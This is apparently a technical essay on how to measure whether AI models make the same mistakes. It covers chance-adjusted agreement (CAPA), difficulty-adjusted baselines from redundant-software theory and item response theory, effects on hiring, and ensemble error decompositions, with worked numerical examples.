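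Majority votes have the same weakness. If models A and B give the same wrong answer, they outvote a third model that is right. If they give different wrong answers, the vote splits three ways, which at least reveals a problem. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves more generally that if no single wrong answer to a question attracts more than half of the wrong responses, then any answer with more than half of all responses must be right. If one wrong answer can attract all the wrong responses, even a unanimous answer may be wrong. An assessor can't tell which case applies without knowing the right answer, so they have to measure the spread of wrong answers beforehand, on questions with known answers.

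Detecting shared errors requires an answer key, even with more sophisticated statistics. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) applied four AI systems to debt covenants in companies' annual reports, then fitted a Dawid–Skene model, a standard way to estimate raters' accuracy from their answers alone. The model estimated that each system found 87–93% of the true cases and correctly rejected 98–99% of the others. But a filing on which all four systems make the same mistake produces the same data as one on which all four are right, so the method counts their shared errors as correct answers.

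### Deriving CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to compare models' answers themselves instead of whether those answers were marked right or wrong. Like error consistency, CAPA divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but it calculates observed and expected agreement differently.

A language model gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. If each model picks an answer at random according to its probabilities, both pick o with probability p₁(o) × p₂(o). Adding these products over the options gives the chance that the models agree on that question. Averaging over all questions gives

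observed agreement = average of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o).

This step needs no answer key, but the next one does. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. CAPA imagines two independent models that give the correct option these probabilities on every question and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Both are right with probability m₁ × m₂. Both are wrong with probability (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂), and if there are k options, they then pick the same wrong one with probability 1 / (k − 1). Therefore

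expected agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) / (k − 1).

When the number of options varies, the formula uses the average of 1 / (k − 1) over the questions. The final ratio is

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the probabilities are unavailable, an assessor can assign a probability of 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others, so that m₁ and m₂ become the models' accuracies. A and B are both right on 840 questions and give the same wrong answer on 24, so their observed agreement is 0.864. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3 = 0.813. CAPA is therefore 0.051 / 0.187, or about 0.27. A CAPA of 0 would mean that they agree as often as the imagined independent models.

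Using the full probabilities can change the result a good deal. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions with two options each. The first model gives option one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Option one is correct only on the first question. Both models prefer it on both questions, so both are right on the first and wrong on the second, and error consistency is 1. Calculated from the probabilities, their observed agreement is 0.61 and their expected agreement is 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21.

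A low CAPA value can therefore come from the models' uncertainty as well as from differences between them. For example, two identical models might give the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 on every question. Observed and expected agreement would both be 0.52, so CAPA would be zero. Zero is the right result if the models pick answers at random from these probabilities, since their errors would be independent. If a system always uses the most probable option, calculating CAPA from the chosen answers makes more sense.

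### Comparison with other measures

The table shows how the measures for A and B would change with the number of matching answers among their 40 shared failures. If errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers, about 13 would match by chance.

| Matching wrong answers | 0 | 13 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.864 | 0.880 |
| Error consistency | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
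| CAPA | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1 |

Error consistency stays the same because it uses only right-or-wrong marks. Raw agreement does change, but like disagreement it mostly reflects accuracy.

Divergence measures, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance, compare the models' full probability distributions over the options. They reflect differences in confidence, but accurate models score as similar largely because they put most of their probability on the correct option. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to adjust these measures for accuracy without losing their useful mathematical properties.

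Applying Cohen's kappa directly to the chosen letters raises a different problem. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each model uses each category, but the letters in a multiple-choice test have no fixed meaning, since the test's author could shuffle them. Image categories keep their meaning from one item to the next, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) calculates a kappa for image recognition using only the images that both systems get wrong. This measure is called misclassification agreement.

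CAPA, too, measures more than matching errors. It would be 0.14 for A and B even if none of their wrong answers matched, because models that share 40 failures are also right together more often than independent models would be. Tieman and Markou measure separately how often two models fail together and how often their wrong answers then match. They count only the questions that at least one model gets wrong, which number 160 for A and B. Both models are wrong on 25% of these, and they give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives 15%, the share of the 160 questions on which they make the same mistake.

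I would report the two parts separately, since the first matters more for a backup and the second for a cross-check. The second is less certain because it is based on only 40 questions, which gives a 95% interval of about 45% to 75%.

### Similar errors in more capable models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models make more similar mistakes. They took 130 models' published answers to MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and divided the models into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they averaged its CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers, because models from the same developer may share training. On both benchmarks, the more accurate models had clearly higher average CAPA.

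The pattern also held within individual categories of both benchmarks, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains much of the pattern. They also found that a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

Kim and colleagues studied over 350 models and reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, how often two models agree when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, this agreement averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, but chance would give only 13%, so the excess was larger relative to chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of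 pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

A regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributed. For the two leaderboards, the table shows the change in agreement when both models are wrong. For the résumé task, it shows the change in the correlation between the models' errors, where an error is the difference between a model's rating and a person's.

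| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not included | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, accuracy made much more difference than whether two models came from the same company. The regression accounted for 34% of the variation on Hugging Face, 61% on Helm and 42% in the résumé task, so knowing a pair's characteristics is a poor substitute for testing the pair.

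One likely reason for the trend is that capable models can rule out implausible options and then fall for the same near-miss, so they agree more often than models that guess. *ADAGE* (2026) tested 14 models on analogy questions and found that those that got an item wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. They chose near-misses more often than unrelated options, and this difference grew with capability. In Amharic, where the models were close to guessing, errors were spread almost evenly over the three types of wrong option.

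Wrong answer keys could also produce some of the trend. The two models described earlier, which correctly answered 50 questions with wrong keys and made 50 independent mistakes elsewhere, would agree on about 97% of their recorded shared failures, nearly all of which are correct answers marked wrong. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the wrong keys remain, so their recorded errors can become more alike even if their real ones do not. Repeating both analyses on benchmarks with carefully checked keys would be worthwhile.

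Two models' errors can also become more similar while their joint failures decrease. Suppose A and B improved to 50 failures each, including 25 shared failures, 20 of them with the same wrong answer. CAPA would rise from 0.27 to 0.43, even though the pair would fail together less often and give the same wrong answer less often than before. A buyer who sees two much better models may expect joint failures to fall faster than they do.

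No published work appears to have retested the capability trend on models released in 2026. This is a serious gap because the best current models are far more capable than those in either 2025 paper. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, still cites both 2025 papers to support its assumption that progress removes models' individual errors faster than their shared ones.

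The newer evidence is only indirect. The 38 models Tieman and Markou studied include versions of GPT-5.6, and pairs still tended to share more wrong answers than a baseline built from the other models' errors would predict. But they held accuracy fixed to study another predictor, so their main results do not show whether better models are more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) suggests they are not. Its two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, had a correlation of only 0.12 between their deviation scores across questions. With 62 questions, however, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, and a single pair could easily be an exception.

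### Effects on hiring

Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate how similar models might affect job applicants. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants in its own ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a random selection of language models, around 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and exclude the other 75%.

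Some of the excluded applicants may be a poor fit for the job, so rejecting them is not necessarily a mistake. The simulation also let several firms pursue the same applicant without running out of places. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which each firm could hire only one applicant, and some of the effects reversed. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

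Of the model-based methods, using a single model gave firms the worst results, measured by whether the applicants whom people had rated highest found jobs. Giving firms the latest model from each of five companies worked best, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Their accuracy apparently made up for the lost diversity.

Extra applications also helped less when firms used similar models, much as a backup helps less when it shares the main system's failures. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

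### Forecasts and free text

For forecasts, researchers compare the size and direction of the errors, because there are no wrong options to match. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the mean to 0.78. All three models tended to overestimate the chance of a yes.

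Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single oracle with some noise. I think the 0.77 correlation between models' errors is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters gave probabilities unrelated to each other or to the outcome, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happened. Their errors would still correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The 0.77 correlation suggests that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of the error, but it does not show that the models reason alike.

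A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, so that the outcome is constant within each group. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends the same separation for agents that approve or reject cases. It also warns that when approval rates differ, the underlying correlations can be very different even if CAPA values are equal.

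*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) directly compared models' forecasts on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and found that the strongest off-the-shelf models made very similar predictions. Grok 4 was third in accuracy, but it was the hardest model to replace in the best combination because its forecasts were less like the others'.

People who copy the models would not provide an independent check either. Spiro looked for signs of such copying in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but not by significantly more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it does not settle whether people copied the models.

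For short answers without options, such as numbers, Goel and colleagues suggest counting exact matches and assuming that independent models would never give the same wrong answer. Expected agreement is then the product of the accuracies, which would give A and B a CAPA of 0.28. The assumption seems too strong for arithmetic, where forgetting to convert a unit could lead many solvers to the same wrong number. Tieman and Markou instead estimate the chance of a match from how often other models' wrong answers match.

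There is no agreed rule for deciding when two mistakes in longer text are the same. Two summaries of a contract might misstate the same deadline in different words, or be nearly identical except that one gets the deadline wrong. Goel and colleagues point out that existing measures of text similarity are sensitive to syntax and style, which makes them unreliable here. Using another model to match the mistakes brings back the problem of graders that make the same mistakes as the models they grade.

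A proper measure would probably have to list the mistakes in each answer, match them between models and estimate how often an unrelated model would make the same ones. Until someone develops such a measure, an assessor can compare the shared failures by hand, which for A and B would mean only 40 pairs of answers.

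## Choosing the baseline: how often would independent models fail together?

The estimate of 10 shared failures for A and B is based on the assumption that all 1,000 questions are equally hard. CAPA and error consistency rest on the same assumption, because they adjust for each model's overall accuracy but not for differences between questions. On a real test, some questions are hard for most models and others are easy for almost all of them, and this alone makes models fail together more often than they would if all questions were equally hard.

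Suppose 200 of the questions are hard and 800 are easy. A and B each fail on 80 of the hard ones (40%) and 20 of the easy ones (2.5%). If they failed independently within each group, they would share 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32 failures on the hard questions and 800 × 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.5 on the easy ones. The baseline rises from 10 to 32.5, and the unexplained excess falls from 30 to 7.5.

The error correlation falls as well. It equals the excess divided by the sum of p × (1 − p) over all questions, where p is the chance of failing that question. With a single rate of 0.1, the sum is 90 and the correlation is 30 / 90 = 0.33. With two groups, the sum is 67.5 and the correlation is 7.5 / 67.5 = 0.11. The evidence for dependence is also much weaker. If each model's number of failures were fixed but the questions it failed were random, 40 shared failures would be more than ten standard deviations above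 the first baseline and only about two above the second.

A and B are still both wrong on the same 40 questions. The two correlations differ only in what the baseline may explain away.

### The difficulty function

The theory behind this calculation predates the Knight and Leveson experiment. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered the population of all programs that programmers might write to one specification. Their difficulty function, θ(x), is the share of that population that fails on input x. They modeled writing two versions separately as drawing two programs at random from the population.

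On any particular input, two such programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². A user meets many different inputs, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all of them. With E for an average and Var for a variance,

p(A and B) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product rule. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the worked example the two terms are 0.01 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.0325, or the 32.5 shared failures in 1,000. Dividing by E[θ] gives the conditional failure rate, 0.1 + 0.0225 / 0.1 = 0.325. Difficulty alone would make B fail on 32.5% of A's failures, compared with the 40% observed.

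If the first program fails, that is evidence that the input was hard, which makes a second failure more likely. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type. In the extreme case, 10% of conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none, so two pumps are no better than one.

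Even when every input is easy for most programs, variation in difficulty can make a majority vote much less reliable than independence would predict. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs in which no input causes more than 10% of the programs to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. The average program fails on two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but with this variation in difficulty it would take seventeen programs to reach that rate.

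The result describes the average over all possible pairs. A particular pair may do much better or worse than that, and might never fail together. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate the difficulty function for a real project, since that would take many separately written programs. This obstacle is largely gone for language models, because hundreds of them have already answered the same public benchmarks, and an assessor can test a few dozen models on private questions.

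### Different methods and different difficulties

Programs written by different methods may find different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function. For one program from each of two methods, the joint failure rate becomes

p(A and B) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than it would if failures were independent. Suppose B still failed on 40% of 200 questions and 2.5% of the rest, but its 200 hard questions were all easy for A. The two models would then share about 4.4 failures on average, fewer than the 10 expected under the product rule.

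Even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of two pairs that each use a single method, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. This inequality does not determine how large the advantage is in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the Knight and Leveson data but negative in an experiment they call rather contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately.

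Choosing a more diverse model can also lower accuracy so much that shared failures increase. A model that failed at random on 35% of all questions would fail independently of A, but it would share 35 failures with A on average. A second model with the same accuracy and the same difficulties as A would be expected to share 32.5.

### Estimating difficulty from many models

Item response theory (IRT) is less crude than dividing questions into hard and easy. It estimates a difficulty for every question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. IRT comes from educational testing, where examiners use difficulty to choose questions and to compare scores from different versions of an exam, according to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026).

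A common form of IRT gives each model one number, its ability, and each item two numbers, its easiness and its discrimination. Then

chance of a right answer = Φ(discrimination × ability + easiness).

The cumulative normal distribution function, Φ, turns any number into a probability. It is 0.5 at 0, 0.84 at 1 and 0.16 at −1. On an item with easiness 0 and discrimination 1, a model of ability 1 is right 84% of the time and a model of ability −1 is right 16% of the time. Raising the easiness to 1 lifts these figures to 98% and 50%. If the easiness stays at 0 and the discrimination drops to 0.2, the figures are 58% and 42%, so the item hardly separates strong models from weak ones.

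Item response theory (IRT) assumes that, given each model's ability and each item's parameters, one model's answer gives no information about another's, so it could serve as a baseline for independence. An assessor fits the abilities and item parameters to the results, subtracts each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and measures how the differences correlate between models.

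*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) used this method to re-examine the finding that language models make strikingly similar errors. It compared four baselines on 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard and 451 models' answers to 11,994 harder questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard. The baselines were the one used by Kim and colleagues, the one used by Goel and colleagues, an IRT model in which all questions were equally difficult, and an IRT model in which difficulty varied.

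The first three baselines left large positive correlations between models. Letting difficulty vary from item to item reduced these correlations greatly on both leaderboards, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. A slightly negative correlation is weak evidence that two models complement each other, because fitting a difficulty to each item makes the models' leftover errors on that item sum to roughly zero, so the average correlation has to be a little below zero.

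The baseline may have removed some of the agreement on the same wrong answer that Kim and colleagues had set out to measure. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so a four-option question counted as four items. If most models choose the same wrong option, the baseline rates that option as hard to reject, and their agreement on it counts as expected. Using whole questions as items gave much the same results, however, so treating options separately is not the main reason for the drop.

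### How similar models hide their similarity

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which models are used to estimate it. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* warns that one model's errors reflect both the difficulty of an item and that model's own weaknesses. Errors from a group of models that share weaknesses also mix the two.

The problem is obvious when an assessor judges difficulty only from A's and B's results. The assessor might class as hard the 160 questions that at least one of them got wrong. Each model fails on 100 of these, or 62.5%, so independent models would share 62.5 failures on average. A and B share only 40, which gives a correlation of −0.60. They appear to complement each other only because the assessor used their errors to define difficulty.

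Jo and colleagues showed a less extreme version with models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty of the models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and could be expected to make similar errors. When the researchers fitted the baseline to the forests alone, the leftover correlations looked like noise. Many items were very easy or very hard for random forests, and the fitted baseline had classed them that way.

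The researchers then added 2 logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every item. As the population became more varied, the estimated difficulties became less extreme and the forests' similarity became apparent. Similarly, on Helm, OpenAI's models showed little excess correlation when the baseline was fitted to them alone, and more as the researchers added other companies' models.

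The artificial models also call for caution, because every item is equally hard for them. Including them pulls the estimated difficulties closer together, which makes real models that agree on hard items look more alike. Adding reference models that are simply bad could have a similar effect, so adding variety to the reference set helps only if the new models are plausible attempts at the task.

Jo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the Helm results. The models may share little beyond the difficulty of the questions, or they may all be so alike that their similarity can't be seen. They find the second explanation plausible, partly on the grounds that Helm contains only closed-source models. But elsewhere they describe the set as including open-weight models, which weakens that argument.

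### Baselines that explain everything

A flexible enough baseline can explain any results. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden item characteristics makes the models' failures independent once we account for them.

To prove this for A and B, we can sort the questions into four kinds: both right, only A wrong, only B wrong and both wrong. Within each kind, a model's chance of failing is either 0 or 1, so learning one model's result tells us nothing more about the other's. The baseline therefore predicts exactly 40 shared failures and leaves no excess. For m models, at most 2^m kinds of question are needed. Such a baseline is useless because it only repeats the results.

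More reasonable baselines can shift in the same direction. The table shows five baselines applied to the same 1,000 questions. The third assumes that a finer measure of difficulty identifies 160 questions on which each model fails half the time, and that each model's other 20 failures are spread over the remaining 840.

| What the baseline takes into account | Expected shared failures | Excess | Remaining correlation |
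|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| 200 hard and 800 easy questions | 32.5 | 7.5 | 0.11 |
| 160 harder and 840 easier questions | 40.5 | −0.5 | −0.01 |
| Whether A or B got the question wrong | 62.5 | −22.5 | −0.60 |
| The exact result on every question | 40 | 0 | undefined |

Jo and colleagues found the same trend when they described each model by several abilities instead of one. As the number of abilities rose to 64, the leftover correlations approached zero on both leaderboards.

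In the Fermi estimates, for example, the correlation between answers from the same model almost disappeared once Fortuna and Bertalanič compared each answer with the average for its own item and run. That was a sensible check on sampling, but using that average as a baseline for diversity would make answers from the same model look independent of each other.

A baseline that uses known features of the items is less able to absorb shared errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič also removed the part of each model's error that varied linearly with the size of the true quantity. Under measures that limit the influence of extreme values, the models' average errors still correlated at 0.60–0.69, almost the same as before. The size of the quantity is only one possible source of difficulty, but this result shows that allowing for difficulty does not always remove the correlation.

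Jo and colleagues recommend that an evaluator start by choosing a varied, representative set of models and questions, and several reasonable baselines. The evaluator should choose the baselines based on a theory of what independent models would have in common, rather than on how well each baseline fits. The evaluator can defend a conclusion that every baseline supports, but should look for the reason if the baselines lead to different conclusions.

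Jo and colleagues' own baselines disagreed, so they fitted an IRT model with two abilities. On Helm, the two abilities collapsed into one that closely followed overall accuracy, which left the question open. On Hugging Face, the models formed two distinct clusters. Accuracy did not explain them, and strength in different subjects did not seem to either, but they roughly matched the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues concluded that the Hugging Face models share some errors for reasons other than difficulty. This conclusion depends on the judgement that the test should detect the effects of a common origin, so the baseline must not adjust for them.

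### Shared defects and protection for the user

Someone deciding whether a pair of models offers enough protection needs the raw joint failure rate on their own kind of work, without subtracting difficulty. If A and B both give a wrong answer about a tax deadline, the user misses the deadline whether the question was hard or the models learned from the same faulty page. The natural comparison is with using A alone. Even if the correlation that remains after subtracting difficulty is only 0.11, all 40 shared failures still occur. The product rule is useful here only as a warning against multiplying the two error rates.

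Models can also be similar yet rarely all fail on the same person. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, many applicants got no interviews, but each firm rejected three-quarters of its applicants. How often models fail together depends on the decisions people make with them as well as on how similar they are.

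Anyone testing whether A and B share defects needs to allow for the difficulty of the inputs. Otherwise almost any two models would appear to share defects. A list of the components A and B have in common can't answer the question. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, model an AI auditor and the system it audits as failing together because of the parts they share, but they acknowledge that reviewers with no parts in common would still miss the same hard inputs.

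The assessor can get a practical baseline for shared defects from other models that are about as accurate as A and B but unrelated to either. The assessor counts how often two different reference models fail on the same question and averages over all pairs. This is safer than estimating each question's difficulty and squaring it, because noise in the estimates inflates the squares. With only ten reference models, squaring would add about 7 expected shared failures to the 32.5 in the worked example, which would hide nearly all of the excess.

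This baseline shows whether A and B are more alike than models usually are. It cannot detect a defect that nearly all models have. If most models learned the same false claim from the web, the reference models will fail on questions about it too, and those questions will look hard. Human answers can help, since a question that most people get right and most models get wrong probably exposes a weakness the models share. Jo and colleagues note that a human baseline requires choosing which people to compare with.

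The cause of the overlap also affects what the user should do about it. If the baseline of 32.5 is right, replacing B with a typical model of the same accuracy would remove only about 7 or 8 of the 40 shared failures. To remove many more, the user would need a model that is better on the hard questions, one that fails on different questions, or a person to review the hard ones.

Reporting results by difficulty lets an assessor answer both questions and helps when the buyer's workload differs from the test. Suppose 38 of the 40 shared failures were on the 200 hard questions and 2 were on the 800 easy ones. If only 50 questions in 1,000 were hard, A and B would share about 12 failures, 6.2 times as many as expected if they failed independently at their new error rates. If 500 were hard, they would share about 96, but the ratio would be only 2.1. The ratio of 4 in the original test therefore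 depends on the mix of questions as much as on the two models.

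## How disagreement enters the error of a group

Some systems combine several models' outputs into one answer, usually by averaging numbers or taking a vote. When the models differ, some of their errors can cancel, depending on how the system combines the outputs and how the evaluator scores the result.

### Averaged predictions

The simplest case is an average scored by squared error. Suppose three models estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

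| | Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 100 | 196 |
| Model 2 | 102 | 4 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 120 | 400 | 256 |
| **Average** | 104 | 168 | 152 |

The average estimate, 104, has a squared error of 16, which is exactly 168 − 152. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that the same subtraction works for any set of predictions:

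group error = average member error − average spread.

They called the spread "ambiguity", so the result is known as the ambiguity decomposition. To derive it, let y be the true value, qᵢ the prediction of model i and q̄ the average prediction. Each model's error has two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y).

When we average over the models, the last term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The average member error is therefore the spread plus the group error. This also holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one and the same weights apply to the errors and the spread.

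Since the spread cannot be negative, the group never does worse than its average member. It can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where model 2 has a squared error of 4.

Calculating the spread does not require the true value, so Krogh and Vedelsby could estimate it from inputs without answers. The average member error is at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some of the models are badly wrong. But averaging removes only the part of the error on which the models differ, so models can agree closely and still share a large error. If the three estimates had been 110, 122 and 140, the spread would still be 152, but the group's squared error would be 576.

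More disagreement therefore helps only if the members' own errors do not grow too much. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small neural networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples, withholding 40 examples from each network. They expected this to raise the individual networks' errors but raise their disagreement by more. The group's error was the same as when every network trained on all 200 examples. In other versions of the experiment, withholding examples sometimes raised the group's error and sometimes lowered it.

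### Errors that more models cannot remove

The ambiguity decomposition applies to predictions that already exist. A formula that Ueda and Nakano published in 1996 gives the error to expect from a way of training models. Imagine training M models over and over on fresh data and recording their predictions for one item. Then:

- bias is the squared difference between the group's long-run average prediction and the true value
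- variance is how much one model's prediction varies between trainings, averaged over the models
- covariance is how much two models' predictions vary together, averaged over the pairs.

For an average of the M predictions,

expected group error = bias + variance / M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance.

Adding models to a group reduces the variance's contribution to the expected error but doesn't remove the contributions of the bias and the covariance. Suppose the bias is 25, the variance 100 and the covariance 40. The expected error is 125 for one model, 85 for three and 71 for ten, and it never falls below 65, however many models are added. If the covariance were zero, the expected error would be 58 for three models and would approach 25 as more were added.

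A group can reduce bias only if its members have different biases. If one model always overestimates by 10 and another always underestimates by 10, each has a squared bias of 100 but their average has none. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) call this reduction "disparity" in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* and point out that it is zero when the members differ only in the random parts of their training. In their test on California house prices, an average of 30 decision trees had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias, so adding more trees of the same kind could have removed almost none of the error.

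### Diversity as a third term

The covariance formula works because the variance of a sum has a simple form, so it does not carry over to other ways of combining and scoring predictions. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found no exact equivalent in earlier work for any score except squared error. Wood and colleagues took a different route and obtained an exact result for a whole family of scores. Leaving aside unavoidable noise in the answers,

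expected group error = average bias + average variance − diversity.

The bias here is the average of the members' biases. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions around the combined prediction, and calculating it doesn't require the right answers. Each score has its own measure of spread and requires its own way of combining predictions.

An important example is cross-entropy, which penalises a model by −ln(p) when it gives the right answer a probability of p. The matching way to combine probabilities is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to one. Suppose two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. Their rescaled geometric mean is 0.90, and its penalty is 0.085 lower than the models' average penalty whether the right answer is yes or no. The ordinary average is 0.835, and its penalty is lower than the models' average penalty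 by 0.01 if the answer is yes and by 0.55 if it is no. With ordinary averaging, the benefit of disagreement therefore depends on the right answer and cannot be calculated from the spread of the predictions alone.

Diversity is subtracted in the formula, so increasing it lowers the error if bias and variance stay fixed, but they seldom do. Wood and colleagues compared groups of small neural networks (20 hidden units each) with groups of larger ones (100 each) at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but the larger ones made better groups because each network was so much better on its own. Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should manage a trade-off between bias, variance and diversity instead of maximising diversity.

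This may also explain why Kuncheva and Whitaker found such weak links between diversity and the benefit of voting. When Wood and colleagues varied only the number of networks in a group, bias and variance stayed constant, and diversity accounted for over 99% of the variation in how far the group beat its average member. When they fixed the number of decision trees at ten and varied their depth, which also changed how good each tree was, the figure fell to about 59%. Choosing between models of different ability is more like the second experiment, where diversity alone is a poor guide for a buyer.

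### Helpful and harmful disagreement in votes

No such formula exists for answers that are simply right or wrong. Suppose two models answer "yes" to a question and a third answers "no". If yes is right, the models' average error rate is one-third, and majority voting lowers it to zero. If no is right, the average error rate is two-thirds, and voting raises it to one. The three answers are the same in both cases, and so is any measure of disagreement calculated from them. Wood and colleagues prove that the problem arises with every way of combining the answers, not just majority voting.

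When a group decides by voting, its error rate can be broken down into the effects of bias, variance and diversity. The bias effect is how often a model's most common answer, over many trainings, is wrong. The variance effect is the change in the error rate because individual trainings depart from that answer. The diversity effect is the average member's error rate minus the group's, and it is negative when voting does harm. By definition, the group's error rate equals the bias effect plus the variance effect minus the diversity effect, so the breakdown is useful for describing a group that has been tested. A buyer cannot use it to predict whether voting will help, because the diversity effect is itself the benefit of voting.

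Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, show how much can depend on where the errors fall. They listed all 28 ways in which three models could each get six of ten questions right. These are the best and worst for a majority vote:

| Number of models right | All three | Two | One | None | Vote is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful disagreement | 0 questions | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 of 10 |
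| Harmful disagreement | 4 questions | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 of 10 |

The models give 18 right answers in both arrangements. In the helpful one, nine questions get exactly the two right answers that a majority needs, so every right answer contributes to a correct majority. In the harmful one, four questions get three right answers, one more than needed, and six get only one, which the other two models outvote.

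For questions with two possible answers, the majority vote's error rate equals the average error rate of the models, minus the share of all votes that were wrong but outvoted, plus the share that were right but outvoted. In the helpful arrangement, 9 of the 30 votes were wrong but outvoted, so the majority vote's error rate is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the harmful arrangement, 6 of the 30 were right but outvoted, so the error rate is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

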